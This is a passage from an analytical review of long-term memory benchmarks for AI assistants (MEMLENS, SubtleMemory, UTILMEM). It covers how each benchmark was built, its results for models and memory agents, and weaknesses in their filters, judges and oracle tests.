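LongMemEval contains only text. LoCoMo's conversations include photos, but *Mem-Gallery* (2026), a benchmark of memory for text and images, reports that showing models those photos improves their LoCoMo scores little or inconsistently. Users send assistants pictures of receipts, products and plants, and an agent working out a total may need to read one of the amounts from a photo. *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a benchmark for this, with 789 questions about long chats that mix text and images. It tests the same five abilities as LongMemEval.

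Of the 789 questions, 246 ask for a fact from one session, 194 concern dates and durations, 116 ask for the latest version of a preference, and 90 have no answer because Ren and colleagues removed the evidence. The other 143 are multi-session questions, each with evidence in three to eight sessions. Fifty of these ask for a sum, such as the total spent on weights, and 46 ask for a count, such as the number of cats the user has. The remaining 47, most of which need only a yes or no, test whether the agent can recognise the same thing in different sessions, as in "Is the new bird the same species as Rio?"

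Each question has four versions of its history, with lengths of 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, counting images. The shortest version averages 14 sessions and 20 images, and the longest averages 93 sessions and 138 images. All four contain the same evidence, so any change in score comes from the added distractor sessions.

### How an image replaces a name

Ren and colleagues start each question by having a language model write a short paragraph that names real things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They find a web photo of one of these things and replace its name in the paragraph with a vaguer phrase and the photo, such as "the bridge shown in" followed by the photo. A model then writes a question that should require both the photo and the text. As in LongMemEval, each fact gets its own session, where the simulated user mentions it only in passing.

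One of the resulting questions is "How many educational board games do I currently have for the kids?" The answer is four, and the evidence is in four sessions:

- While asking how to turn a logic puzzle into a life-sized game, the user mentions buying Brainvita, a peg-jumping puzzle.
- In a session about games for children of different ages, they mention a homemade "sight word bingo" board.
- In a session about reward systems, they mention that their sister gave the children Sum Swamp, a game about adding and subtracting.
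- In a session about story-based games, they say they have just added another game to the collection and attach a photo of it on the playroom mat with other games.

The text mentions a fourth game but never names it, so an agent without the photo can count three educational games but can't determine whether the fourth is educational too. Other questions require a number from a photo. One asks for the total spent on expansions for the game Arkham Horror. The answer is $59.99 + $64.95 = $124.94, but one of the two prices appears only on the box in the photo.

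A language model rejected candidate questions it could answer from the text alone, and human reviewers then checked the rest. Of about 20,000 candidates, 789 remained. Even so, the text gives away the answer in two of the published examples. One asks whether a "creepy plant" is the same type as Monty, the user's Monstera. The text describes Monty's "fenestrated leaves" and later mentions the new plant's "big fenestrated leaves", so a reader could guess "yes" without the photo. Another asks how much the user spent on German-language board games. The text gives both prices, $35 and $45, and identifies the second game as a German edition.

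Some multi-session questions are designed to be answerable without an image. Ren and colleagues classify 19.6% of the benchmark as answerable from text. This group consists of the 90 unanswerable questions and some multi-session ones, so about 65 multi-session questions need only text and 78 depend on an image.

To check this dependence, MEMLENS tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro on the written evidence without the photos. Both models scored 0% on the multi-session questions that depend on images. They probably declined to guess, since some of those questions are yes-or-no and guessing would get about half of them right. The benchmark's standard prompt tells models to reply "Insufficient information" when the conversation does not support an answer. Some of the text could therefore still contain clues, despite the score of zero.

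*MemRR* (2026), a later benchmark, raises a different objection, that images in MEMLENS mostly serve as context or show what an entity looks like. That is true of the board-game question, where the photo replaces a name. The agent has to recognise one object, and the rest is ordinary counting across sessions.

### Results by history length

Ren and colleagues tested 27 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, by full-context reading. They stopped at 128,000 tokens because many of the models could not accept longer inputs. They also tested seven memory agents at all four lengths, but used a sample of 195 questions, 35 of them multi-session, because the agents were much slower. An LLM judge graded the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models and four of the agents.

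| System | Single-session facts, 32K | Single-session facts, 128K | Multi-session, 32K | Multi-session, 64K | Multi-session, 128K | Multi-session, 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 54.8 | 51.6 | 44.1 | 35.7 | 28.7 | – |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 57.3 | 55.8 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 29.4 | – |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 74.4 | 43.1 | 30.1 | 27.3 | 22.4 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.5 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 21.7 | – |
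| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0 | 19.5 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 2.8 | – |
| MemAgent-7B (agent) | 18.0 | 14.8 | 25.7 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 22.9 |
| Mem0 (agent) | 13.1 | 8.2 | 25.7 | 22.9 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| M3C (agent) | 8.2 | 8.2 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| M2A (agent) | 14.8 | 21.3 | 8.6 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 11.4 |

Only the first three models in the table score above 30% on multi-session questions at 32,000 tokens, and none of the 27 models does at 128,000 tokens. None of the seven agents reaches 30% at any length.

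Even these low scores overstate how well the systems combine facts. Across all the systems at 32,000 tokens, the judge accepted 47.3% of answers to yes-or-no questions, about what guessing would achieve, but only 11.7% of counts and 6.8% of sums. A system that guessed on the yes-or-no questions and got everything else wrong could score up to about 16% overall. M3C seems to be such a case, since it does three times as well on multi-session questions as on single facts even though its retriever finds only 26% of the needed sessions on average.

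The agents' scores are also imprecise, since each of the 35 questions is worth almost three points. Nor are these scores directly comparable with the models' scores on all 143 questions. At 32,000 tokens, Gemini-3.1-Pro scores 45.7% on the agents' 35 questions and 32.2% on all 143, while GPT-5.4 scores 17.1% and 28.2%. Gemini's 16 correct answers on the 35 questions are still well ahead of the best agents' nine at that length.

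### How models and agents lose the evidence

With full-context reading, all the evidence is in the prompt, but the models use it less reliably as the history grows. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, their average accuracy on single-session facts falls by about 20 points. They also become overconfident, correctly declining only about 45% of unanswerable questions, down from about 75%. A user who asks for a total may therefore get a confident answer that leaves out a purchase.

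The memory agents are much less sensitive to length, because they pass only selected material to the answering model. Six of the seven stay within 7 points of their overall score from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They lose information mainly when they store the images. Four of the agents, including Mem0 and MemAgent-7B, accept only text, so Ren and colleagues gave them captions written by the model BLIP-2. If a caption mentions a board game without naming it, no later step can recover the name. M2A and M3C receive the original images but store only embeddings, so the answering model never receives the images themselves.

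The cleanest comparison is between M2A and its underlying model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which was also tested alone with the full context. On the same 195 questions at 32,000 tokens, the model alone scored 50.8% and M2A 15.4%. Of the 35 multi-session questions, the model alone answered eight correctly and M2A answered three.

The agents also trail the best models because all seven use small language models of at most 8 billion parameters. When Ren and colleagues replaced Mem0's model with GPT-4.1-mini, its overall score rose from 32.5% to 43.2% and its multi-session score from 25.0% to 33.3%.

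MEMLENS gives each system a finished history. *C3M* (2026) instead replays the histories for the 195 questions one session at a time and holds back the question until the end, as in LongMemEval. It also limits how much the memory can hold, so agents must choose what to keep.

### The oracle test

Ren and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type, and labelled 73% of multi-session errors at 128,000 tokens as "reasoning" errors. But they used a simple rule that counted any wrong number in reply to a counting or arithmetic question as a computation slip, whether the model had added incorrectly or missed a purchase.

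Ren and colleagues used an oracle test to separate these causes, giving two models the evidence for each question without distractor sessions. GPT-5.4 answered 100% of the multi-session questions correctly and Gemini-3.1-Pro 90.21%, compared with 28.2% and 32.2% when they read the 32,000-token histories. They conclude that multi-session questions are "retrieval-bounded" rather than "reasoning-bounded". On this view, the models can count and add well enough but fail to collect everything they need from a long conversation.

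How much this proves depends on what the models received, which the paper describes in two ways. The main text and results table describe the input as "evidence facts" with their images, but the appendix refers to whole evidence sessions. The number of questions is also unclear. The table gives 634, the number that depend on images, but no whole number of correct answers out of 634 gives GPT-5.4's overall score of 93.13%. That score matches 651 correct out of the 699 answerable questions. The multi-session scores therefore appear to cover all 143 multi-session questions, including the 65 or so that need no image. GPT-5.4 answered all 143 correctly, and Gemini answered 129 correctly.

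If the input to the oracle test was facts and images, as the more detailed description indicates, the models did not have to find the right sessions or pick out the relevant facts within them. A session has about ten turns, with assistant replies of several hundred words, and the purchase of a puzzle may take up half a sentence. In the board-game question, a model could get the right answer by counting the four facts it was given. GPT-5.4's perfect score shows that it can combine facts already picked out for it, but not that it would find them if given the right sessions.

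The results on short histories suggest that finding the relevant sessions is only part of the problem. A 32,000-token history has about 14 sessions, of which three to eight contain evidence for a multi-session question. GPT-5.4 has all of them in its prompt, yet its score falls from 100% in the oracle test to 28.2%. Making the history four times as long lowers its score by only another 6.5 points, and Gemini's by only 2.8. If the main difficulty were picking out the relevant sessions, the extra distractors should reduce scores more, although scores this close to guessing have limited room to fall.

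Some of the loss comes from refusals. At 32,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 declined to answer 252 of the 699 answerable questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 59% of the multi-session ones. A model may refuse because it missed the evidence, or because it found evidence but was unsure it had all of it. The standard prompt also requires the answer "with no extra output", so a model without a separate thinking phase can't list the purchases before adding them up. Thinking did not reliably help. In the Qwen3-VL family, the thinking version of the largest model scored 25.2% on multi-session questions, compared with 18.9% for the ordinary version, but the thinking version of the 30-billion-parameter model scored 11.9%, compared with 18.9% for its ordinary version.

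Giving the models only the complete evidence sessions, as in LongMemEval's oracle setting, would help distinguish between these explanations. If GPT-5.4 still scored near 100%, the difficulty would be finding the right sessions among the others. If it scored much lower, it would be overlooking or misjudging facts within those sessions.

The agents' retrieval records don't settle the question either, because Ren and colleagues counted retrieval as successful if it found at least half of the evidence sessions. Mem0 and Memory-T1 retrieved 82% to 89% of the needed sessions on average, and Ren and colleagues report that 87% to 95% of the two agents' errors came after successful retrieval. But if a count needs six sessions and the agent retrieves only three, they would still classify a wrong answer as a failure of comprehension.

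In *Retrieved but Not Delivered*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on original messages instead of extracted facts. For each of the 173 answerable questions in the agents' sample, they gave the model ten messages, including any images. When their retriever chose the messages, it found on average 20.2% of those listed as evidence, and the model answered 41.6% of the questions correctly. When they supplied the listed messages directly and used others only to fill any remaining places, coverage rose to 99.4%, but accuracy rose only to 43.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the listed messages may not have been necessary, but this model clearly fails many questions even when it has the evidence.

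Larger models gained more from complete evidence, with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B improving by 9.8 points and Qwen3-VL-32B by 11.6. Finding the evidence may therefore matter more for models that are better at using it. If so, Ren and colleagues' conclusion is more plausible for GPT-5.4 than for the small models inside most memory agents. However, these gains are averages over all question types, and most of the answerable questions are not multi-session.

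Jiang and colleagues also compared the same retrieved messages with and without their images. The images raised accuracy on single-session facts from 11.5% to 55.7%. But on multi-session questions, the 8-billion-parameter model got six of 35 right with the images and eight without, a difference that means little with so few questions. A likely reason the images didn't help is that the model usually gets the total wrong anyway, because it has missed or miscounted the items mentioned in the text.

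## SubtleMemory: deciding whether related memories add up, differ or conflict

When a user asks how many plants they have bought, the agent can add up every purchase it finds. Other related facts should not be added together, because they apply in different situations or contradict each other. After finding related facts, the agent still has to work out how they fit together. *SubtleMemory* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,522 questions and small tasks to test this.

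### Three relations between facts

Wang and colleagues call facts complementary if they are compatible and bear on the same question. In one of their examples, a user is helping a cousin study Korean city symbols, and the assistant mentions that Busan's flower is the camellia and Ulsan's is the pear flower. In another session, the assistant drafts a display card caption that names the rose as Incheon's flower. The user later asks which flower belongs to each of the three cities. The agent needs both sessions to answer and has to match each flower to the right city, since one of the listed wrong answers swaps the flowers of Incheon and Ulsan.

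Facts are "nuanced" if they look alike but hold under different conditions. For example, Amara, a simulated user who designs science programmes, likes pale wood and uncluttered rooms at home but uses bold colours and playful layouts in children's workshops. If she asks for a display kit for a toy-car activity at a museum, the agent should pick the bright kit over the pale wood one. The condition can also be a date. The clubs of the Serbian sports society Crvena zvezda had won 854 trophies as of 1 June 2024 and 870 as of 1 December, so the right number depends on the date in the question.

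Contradictory facts cannot both be true. For example, a user called Julian likes to unwind with nature documentaries in one session, but in another he finds them boring and never chooses them. When he wants a hotel's media-preference card filled in, the agent should leave that preference open and ask him about it. With GPT-5.4 writing the answers, the memory system MemOS left documentaries off the list and marked the card ready to send, while Mem0 reported no remembered media preferences. The judge scored both answers as wrong.

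Only some of these questions require facts from more than one session. A nuanced question usually asks for one fact, and the similar facts in other sessions act as distractors. Complementary questions are either "multi-evidence", like the one about flowers, or "any-one", where any of several facts is enough. For example, an agent can fill in a coffee order for a user called Lars if it knows either that he drinks black coffee or that he takes no milk or sugar. Contradictions require several sessions, because an agent that finds only one side has no reason to suspect a problem. The published percentages imply 211 multi-evidence questions, and there are 377 contradictions, so about 39% of the benchmark requires combining sessions.

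### How Wang and colleagues built the histories

The questions are based on 1,090 groups of related facts. Half concern the preferences and habits of ten simulated users, taken from an earlier dataset of user profiles. The other half concern the outside world and come from five public question-answering datasets. GPT-5.4 wrote the variations on each fact, the sessions and the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro filtered them, so that no model filtered its own output.

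Users reveal their preferences indirectly. Amara asks for a routine to stop overbuying decorations and mentions that the pieces she keeps after every clear-out have simple lines, lighter wood and soft neutral colours, but she never says that she likes Scandinavian design. The filter rejected sessions that stated the preference outright and sessions that were too indirect for a reader to infer it. Facts about the world are easier to spot because someone usually states them plainly, as with the flowers.

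SubtleMemory has ten histories, one per user, averaging 236 sessions and about 212,000 tokens. That is roughly 900 tokens per session and two sessions per group of facts. Most cross-session questions therefore probably need only two or three sessions, fewer than the three to eight in MEMLENS, and most of the distractor sessions hold evidence for other questions.

To check that the questions depend on the history, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the 815 questions about the outside world without any history. It answered 1.23% correctly, compared with 95.46% when it received the annotated evidence sessions. The gap is less conclusive than it looks, because the prompt in both tests forbade outside knowledge. GPT-5.4 may have known an answer, such as Busan's flower, but declined to give it. The check is more convincing for contradictions, where the right answer depends on what the sessions contained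 and the score without them was zero.

Wang and colleagues report no such check for the 707 questions about users. They instructed Gemini to reject questions that a model could answer from the wording or from stereotypes, but a few such questions may remain. For example, someone who knew nothing about Amara might well choose the bright kit for a children's activity.

### Doubtful contradictions

Two of the researchers also checked 150 items by hand, without seeing the intended relation, and on average judged 95.9% of them valid. Contradictions scored slightly lower, at 93.8% on whether the facts were truly irreconcilable. Some of the published examples suggest that this figure is too high.

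The contradictions about the outside world come from AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions with several right answers. Wang and colleagues picked two answers to the same question and removed the qualifiers that reconciled them. In one resulting item, *The Fault in Our Stars* is young adult fiction in one session and realistic fiction in another, which counts as a contradiction even though a novel can be both. Mem0 with GPT-5.4 answered that it was a young adult novel whose display card gave the genre as realistic fiction, and the judge marked this wrong for explaining the conflict away.

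Changes of mind raise a different problem. Unlike LongMemEval, which counts the latest version of a fact as right, SubtleMemory has a prompt that tells the model not to let a newer statement override an older one unless the context identifies it as an update or correction. This is reasonable, because people sometimes mention old facts late. But the paper's own illustration of a contradiction is a user who "no longer wants" minimalist interiors and "now prefers" a vintage style, which most readers would take as an update. An agent that followed the newer preference would fail by the paper's standard and probably please the user. (MEME and RECON, two later benchmarks, test what a changed fact implies for other facts.)

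### Results by relation

Wang and colleagues tested eleven setups: six separate memory systems, two assistant programs with their own memory (OpenClaw and MetaClaw), and OpenClaw with each of three memory systems plugged in. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of these setups in 2026, with GPT-5.4 writing the answers.

| Memory system | Multi-evidence | Any-one | Nuanced | Contradictory | All |
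|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 + OpenClaw | 70.1 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 45.6 | 71.3 |
| A-Mem | 58.3 | 61.3 | 84.2 | 50.4 | 70.0 |
| Mem0 | 61.1 | 61.3 | 83.5 | 46.2 | 69.0 |
| EverMemOS | 63.5 | 66.7 | 84.6 | 37.1 | 68.1 |
| OpenClaw | 62.6 | 55.3 | 81.6 | 25.5 | 62.5 |
| MemOS | 51.2 | 58.0 | 74.0 | 23.9 | 56.8 |
| MetaClaw | 15.6 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 19.1 | 20.3 |
| Oracle setting | 79.6 | 87.3 | 94.6 | 68.7 | 85.4 |

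Across the eleven setups, scores on multi-evidence questions ranged from 15.6% to 70.1%, compared with 79.6% in the oracle setting. The best score on contradictions was 50.4%, compared with 68.7% in the oracle setting. Most systems did far better on nuanced questions, which usually need only one fact.

The number of sessions cannot be the whole explanation, though. Any-one questions also need only one fact, yet most systems did little better on them than on multi-evidence questions, and some did worse. Many any-one questions don't state the preference they depend on. For example, one asks the agent to choose two books from a list, and the agent has to discover that the user likes African classics.

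The scores are fairly stable. When Wang and colleagues reran six of the systems on two histories, no overall score moved by more than 1.6 points. However, each system used its default or recommended settings, with no common limit on how much it could store or retrieve, so the table compares whole products rather than their designs. The table also has no result for a model given the full history in its context, although the histories are short enough to fit.

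In the oracle setting, GPT-5.4 correctly handled 91.7% of contradictions about the outside world, but only 68.7% of contradictions overall. If both scores come from the same answers, it correctly handled only about 47% of contradictions about users. One likely reason is that the evidence about users is indirect, so a model has to infer both preferences before it can notice that they conflict. The tasks may also encourage models to choose between the preferences, because a form with an empty field looks unfinished.

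### The effect of a stronger prompt

These results depend on a prompt that tells the model to look for conflicts. Wang and colleagues chose it after comparing two versions in the oracle setting, on one history with 141 questions. The softer version gives general advice, such as asking for clarification when facts lead to different answers. The stronger one defines a conflict, lists cases that do not count as one, and tells the model to begin its reply by saying the matter is unclear, then state both sides.

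| Answering model | Contradictory, soft prompt | Contradictory, strong prompt | All, soft prompt | All, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 80.6 | 85.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.1 | 41.7 | 68.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.3 | 33.3 | 67.4 | 63.1 |

The stronger prompt helped every model with contradictions, but it made GPT-4o-mini worse overall. That model's score on multi-evidence questions fell from 86.4% to 59.1%, perhaps because it started treating compatible facts as conflicting. The samples are small, and GPT-5.4's gain on contradictions was only six questions out of 36. Still, an everyday assistant without such detailed instructions would probably miss more contradictions than the main results suggest.

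### Where the answers are lost

To find out which stage loses the answer, Wang and colleagues compared three conditions:

- In the oracle setting, the model reads the original evidence sessions, as in LongMemEval.
- In the "perfect retrieval" setting, the memory system first processes the whole history. The researchers then give the model whatever records the system wrote from the evidence sessions.
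- In the default setting, the system stores and retrieves as usual.

Let S_O be the set of questions the model answers correctly in the oracle setting. S_P is the subset of those that it also gets right with perfect retrieval, and S_D is the subset of S_P that it still gets right in the default setting. The two success rates are then

P(preserve) = |S_P| / |S_O| and P(retrieve) = |S_D| / |S_P|

A low first rate suggests that the system lost or distorted details when it stored them, while a low second rate suggests that it kept them but failed to fetch them. The table gives both rates as percentages, again with GPT-5.4. "Complementary" combines multi-evidence and any-one questions.

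| Memory system | Complementary, preserved | Complementary, retrieved | Contradictory, preserved | Contradictory, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 91.6 | 70.4 | 83.8 | 71.9 |
| OpenClaw | 93.0 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 34.2 |
| Mem0 | 87.0 | 74.2 | 68.7 | 73.6 |
| EverMemOS | 86.6 | 78.8 | 60.6 | 72.0 |
| MemOS | 79.3 | 74.7 | 42.9 | 55.9 |
| MemoBase | 44.5 | 65.4 | 21.6 | 64.3 |

When facts have to be added together, the better systems lose accuracy mainly at retrieval. On multi-evidence questions, A-Mem scored 77.7% with perfect retrieval, only two points below the oracle setting, but 58.3% in its default setup. OpenClaw's score fell from 79.1% with perfect retrieval to 62.6% by default.

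*EvoMemState* (2026) found a similar weakness on another benchmark, where the right answer depends on memories linked by updates, conflicts or constraints. Three of the five systems it tested missed some of the required memories in 58% to 62% of cases.

Accuracy on contradictions falls more during storage. Mem0's score on them dropped from 68.7% in the oracle setting to 51.7% with perfect retrieval, then only to 46.2% by default. Wang and colleagues suggest that conflicting facts interfere with each other in memory. For instance, if a system overwrites an old record whenever a new one disagrees, the model never sees the conflict. A-Mem and OpenClaw, which preserved the most overall, both keep the original sessions alongside their processed records. Keeping the text is not enough, though, since OpenClaw's retrieval rate for contradictions was only 34.2%.

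The two rates do not account for every correct answer. Of the 259 contradictions A-Mem answered correctly in the oracle setting, it also answered 217 correctly with perfect retrieval, and 156 of those correctly by default. But it answered 190 correctly by default in total, so the other 34 were questions it had failed in at least one of the easier settings.

The discrepancy is much larger for Mem0 plugged into OpenClaw, which scored 19.6% on contradictions with "perfect" retrieval and 45.6% with its own retrieval. Its preservation rate of 27.4% therefore cannot be a good measure of what it stored, especially as Mem0 alone reached 68.7%. The combined system may have found useful records from sessions the annotators had not listed, or the test may have presented the records in a less helpful form.

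The oracle setting is not always an upper limit. On two histories with 77 contradictions, Qwen3.7-Plus answered 46.8% correctly from A-Mem's records and 39.0% from the original sessions. The difference is only six questions, but a contradiction may be easier to notice when a short record states a preference plainly than when a long chat only implies it.

### Other tests of conflicting memories

How memory systems rank on contradictions depends on what the benchmark counts as a correct response. The histories in *MemConflict* (Tao et al., 2026) average 52 sessions and 204,000 tokens, about as long as SubtleMemory's. *EMIR²* (2026) reports that MemOS answered 43.8% of MemConflict's questions about static contradictions correctly, compared with 26.4% for A-Mem and 19.4% for Mem0. MemOS comes last of the three on SubtleMemory's contradictions, where the agent is supposed to leave the contradiction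 open rather than resolve it as in MemConflict. All three systems did much better on MemConflict's context-dependent questions, at 71% to 84%, just as they do better on SubtleMemory's nuanced questions.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, focus on conflicts that an agent cannot resolve from memory. Their benchmark, TANGLE, contains 541 such conflicts. In some, each preference is right in its own context, but the request doesn't say which context applies. Amara, for instance, might ask for a colour scheme without saying whether it is for her flat or a workshop. The agent could ask her, or suggest one scheme for each.

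TANGLE also measures how often the records a system returns contain the complete conflict. They did in 91.7% of cases for Letta, 69.1% for Mem0, 47.0% for A-Mem and 46.2% for MemOS. The figures for Mem0 and MemOS are close to their preservation rates for contradictions in SubtleMemory, but A-Mem's is far below its 83.8%. TANGLE's conflicts are more complicated, with eight to eleven memories each, so a system has more chances to lose a necessary part.

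Yang and colleagues score answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including whether the agent notices the conflict, explains it, and asks a useful question, rather than marking them right or wrong. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and supplied all the relevant memories. Every model scored lowest on asking for the missing information. The problem was worst when a user's habits kept changing, for example when someone repeatedly took up and abandoned a routine. The models described the history accurately but often recommended a fixed plan as if the latest habit would last.

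## UTILMEM: writing long answers that draw on many sessions

Most of the questions covered so far have short answers, such as a total, a date or the name of a flower. People also ask assistants to use what they said in earlier sessions to write something longer, such as a study guide for a whole course. *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,717 such requests. One asks for a financial plan that covers debts in collection, a disputed hospital charge, savings for a move, a car decision, and whether to rent or buy.

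UTILMEM grades how much of a good answer a response contains, because a financial plan that leaves out a hospital charge is still somewhat useful, unlike a count that misses an item.

The requests fall into five domains, each based on a public dataset: students' chats with an AI tutor, Reddit questions about personal finance, Reddit posts about mental health, fitness questions, and annual reports of large US companies. Language models turned material that was not already dialogue into chats. For finance and mental health, Qing and colleagues combined posts on different topics into one user's history. A judge model rejected combinations that could not describe one person, such as posts with conflicting ages.

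The facts in different sessions are therefore mostly parallel, and the agent must collect and arrange them. In fitness, however, each new session builds on the earlier ones. One user asks for the full progression of exercises, sets and repetitions since the start of their knee rehabilitation, so the agent must put the sessions in order.

In UTILMEM, the median number of evidence sessions is six for learning and fitness, five for company reports, four for mental health and three for finance. By the same count, LongMemEval-S has a median of two. Histories in both benchmarks average roughly 120,000 tokens.

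However, UTILMEM's evidence may be easier to search for. Qing and colleagues told the question-writing model to use words that appear in the sessions, and most of their published examples name nearly every topic the answer should cover. Searching for "disputed hospital charge" leads straight to the right session, while a question like "How many plants have I bought?" doesn't name any of the purchases.

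### The session-removal filter

A language model wrote ten candidate questions for each set of evidence sessions, under instructions that a complete answer must need all of them. Qing and colleagues then tested each candidate by taking sessions away:

1. Qwen3-235B answers the question with all the evidence sessions in its prompt.
2. The researchers remove some of the sessions at random, and the model answers again.
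3. They remove more, until about half are gone and at least one is left, and the model answers a third time.
4. Two judge models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each compare the first answer with the second and the second with the third.

A question stays in the benchmark only if both judges find that the answer got worse each time, which takes four matching verdicts.

This is good evidence that the answer depends on more than one session, but it does not show that every session is necessary. Suppose a question has six evidence sessions, and the researchers remove one in the first round and two in the second. The other three are never tested. A question that needs only two of the six can also pass if each round happens to remove one of those two. The chance is 2 × (1/6) × (2/5), or about 13%. Qing and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one sequence of removals per question and that the evidence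 sets may not be minimal.

The filter is also more likely to keep some kinds of question than others. A question asking for a recap of five assignments is likely to pass, because the answer becomes less complete with each session removed. A question asking for a total may fail, because the answer is already wrong after the first removal and the judges may not agree that a second wrong total is worse.

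Another weakness is that the judges' prompt reveals which answer should be worse. It always labels answer A as written with more context and answer B as written with less. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that LLM judges favoured responses labelled as recent, and preferred those labelled as human-written to those labelled as machine-written, but almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations. The study did not test labels about the amount of context, but a similar bias could let weak questions through UTILMEM's filter.

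Two graduate students checked 50 items during development and passed at least 45 of them. Qing and colleagues then revised the prompts and generated the final benchmark, so this check does not directly cover the released questions.

### Distractors that share words with the evidence

UTILMEM's main distractors use the same words as the evidence but are about something else. LongMemEval's distractors come from unrelated topics, and BEAM's come from other parts of the same user's story.

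For each evidence session, Qwen3-Max first proposes several subjects for a distractor, each with five to ten words or phrases to borrow from the evidence. It then writes conversations on each subject, about as long as the original session. These conversations have to use the borrowed words naturally, make the new subject obvious to a human reader, and neither copy nor contradict the evidence.

For example, one user asks how their body responded as their long runs increased. A distractor describes a robotic rover that showed worrying signs of strain during a "2.5-hour field test". Another user wants a routine for moments when they freeze in therapy, and the distractor is about a rescue dog that freezes at the vet's.

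Qing and colleagues also add sessions from the other four domains as weaker distractors, which brings each history to about 60 to 70 sessions. A person could easily ignore the rover, but an embedding model may rank it highly because it shares so much vocabulary with the question.

### Scoring against an answer from clean evidence

There is no single correct study guide, so Qing and colleagues generate a reference answer for each question. Qwen3-235B writes it from the evidence sessions alone, and this reference scores 10 points by definition. The same model then answers from whatever each memory system retrieves, so differences between the two answers should come from the context rather than the model's writing ability.

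GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 compare the new answer with the reference. They rate five aspects (factual accuracy, completeness, invented facts, unsupported inferences and overall meaning) on a four-step scale from intact to severe. They then choose a score from 1 to 10, and a severe problem in one aspect limits the score however good the rest is. Qing and colleagues average the two judges' scores and convert the mean, RS, to a percentage:

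NR = (RS − 1) / 9 × 100

An average of 6.3 out of 10 thus becomes about 59%. The paper also reports the share of answers that score 6 or lower, which it treats as showing a clear loss.

That cutoff is imprecise. Under the rubric, an answer scores 7 if it has one clear problem but its main facts and conclusion are intact, and 6 if it has one clear problem of limited effect. Many answers could fit either description. On the 1,717 answers from plain retrieval, the judges gave the same score 43% of the time and were within one point 83% of the time. The average scores are therefore more reliable than the shares of answers below the cutoff.

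Two GPT models may also agree because they share a bias. In *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?*, Sharma and Lall (2026) found that a judge's leniency on LoCoMo varied with answer length, so its agreement with a human grader differed between memory systems. UTILMEM's answers are much longer than LoCoMo's, and Qing and colleagues have no large human evaluation to compare the scores with.

GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, helped filter them and also graded the answers. Qwen3-235B wrote many of the conversations, all the reference answers and most of the answers being tested. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges often favour models trained on text the judge generated, particularly on subjective questions. It is unclear whether this applies here. If it does, it should shift the scores more than the ranking of memory systems, because Qwen3-235B wrote the answers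 for all of them.

### Raw text did best and extracted facts worst

Qing and colleagues tested plain retrieval of the original text with three embedding models, and six other setups that process the conversations before storing them. The table shows the percentage of the reference score that each setup kept when Qwen3-235B wrote the answers. The last column gives the share of answers that scored 6 or lower.

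| Memory system | Learning | Finance | Mental health | Fitness | Company reports | Average | Clear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) | 48.7 | 69.7 | 55.2 | 67.6 | 55.1 | 59.3 | 49.2 |
| A-Mem | 45.6 | 67.4 | 51.8 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 56.0 | 54.4 |
| EverMemOS | 41.7 | 58.4 | 49.2 | 55.9 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 69.0 |
| MemOS | 39.8 | 57.2 | 47.9 | 54.1 | 38.5 | 47.5 | 69.9 |
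| LangMem | 33.2 | 49.6 | 42.8 | 47.3 | 30.7 | 40.7 | 80.6 |
| Mem0 with graph | 8.9 | 24.7 | 32.1 | 26.2 | 2.8 | 18.9 | 97.8 |
| Mem0 | 7.4 | 22.1 | 30.8 | 24.4 | 1.7 | 17.3 | 98.3 |

Plain retrieval kept about 59% of the reference score with every embedding model. Mem0, which stores short facts that a language model extracts from the conversations, kept 17.3%. Linking those facts in a graph added less than two points. Qing and colleagues conclude that extraction discards details and reasoning that no later step can restore.

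The number of evidence sessions does not explain the differences between domains. Learning and fitness both have a median of six, yet plain retrieval scores 19 points higher on fitness. One possible reason is that fitness sessions refer back to earlier ones, so a fact from a missed session may turn up again in another.

Scores on short-answer benchmarks would not have predicted this ranking. Li and colleagues found that on LoCoMo, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the answering model, Mem0 answered 73.6% of questions correctly and A-Mem 58.8%, but on UTILMEM, A-Mem is 39 points ahead of Mem0.

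Other evidence also suggests that extraction loses useful information, but the losses are much smaller. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) stored LoCoMo's conversations in different forms and used the same search method on each. GPT-5-mini answered 77.9% of questions correctly from raw excerpts and 72.2% from facts extracted in the style of Mem0. In a similar comparison in *Fidelity Before Structure*, An (2026) found that raw excerpts scored 15.9 points higher on a subset of LoCoMo and 22.0 points higher on LongMemEval-S. Other results favour extraction. Wu and colleagues found that extracted facts helped with LongMemEval's multi-session questions, and Sharma and Lall found extraction systems more accurate than raw text when the answering model could read many items.

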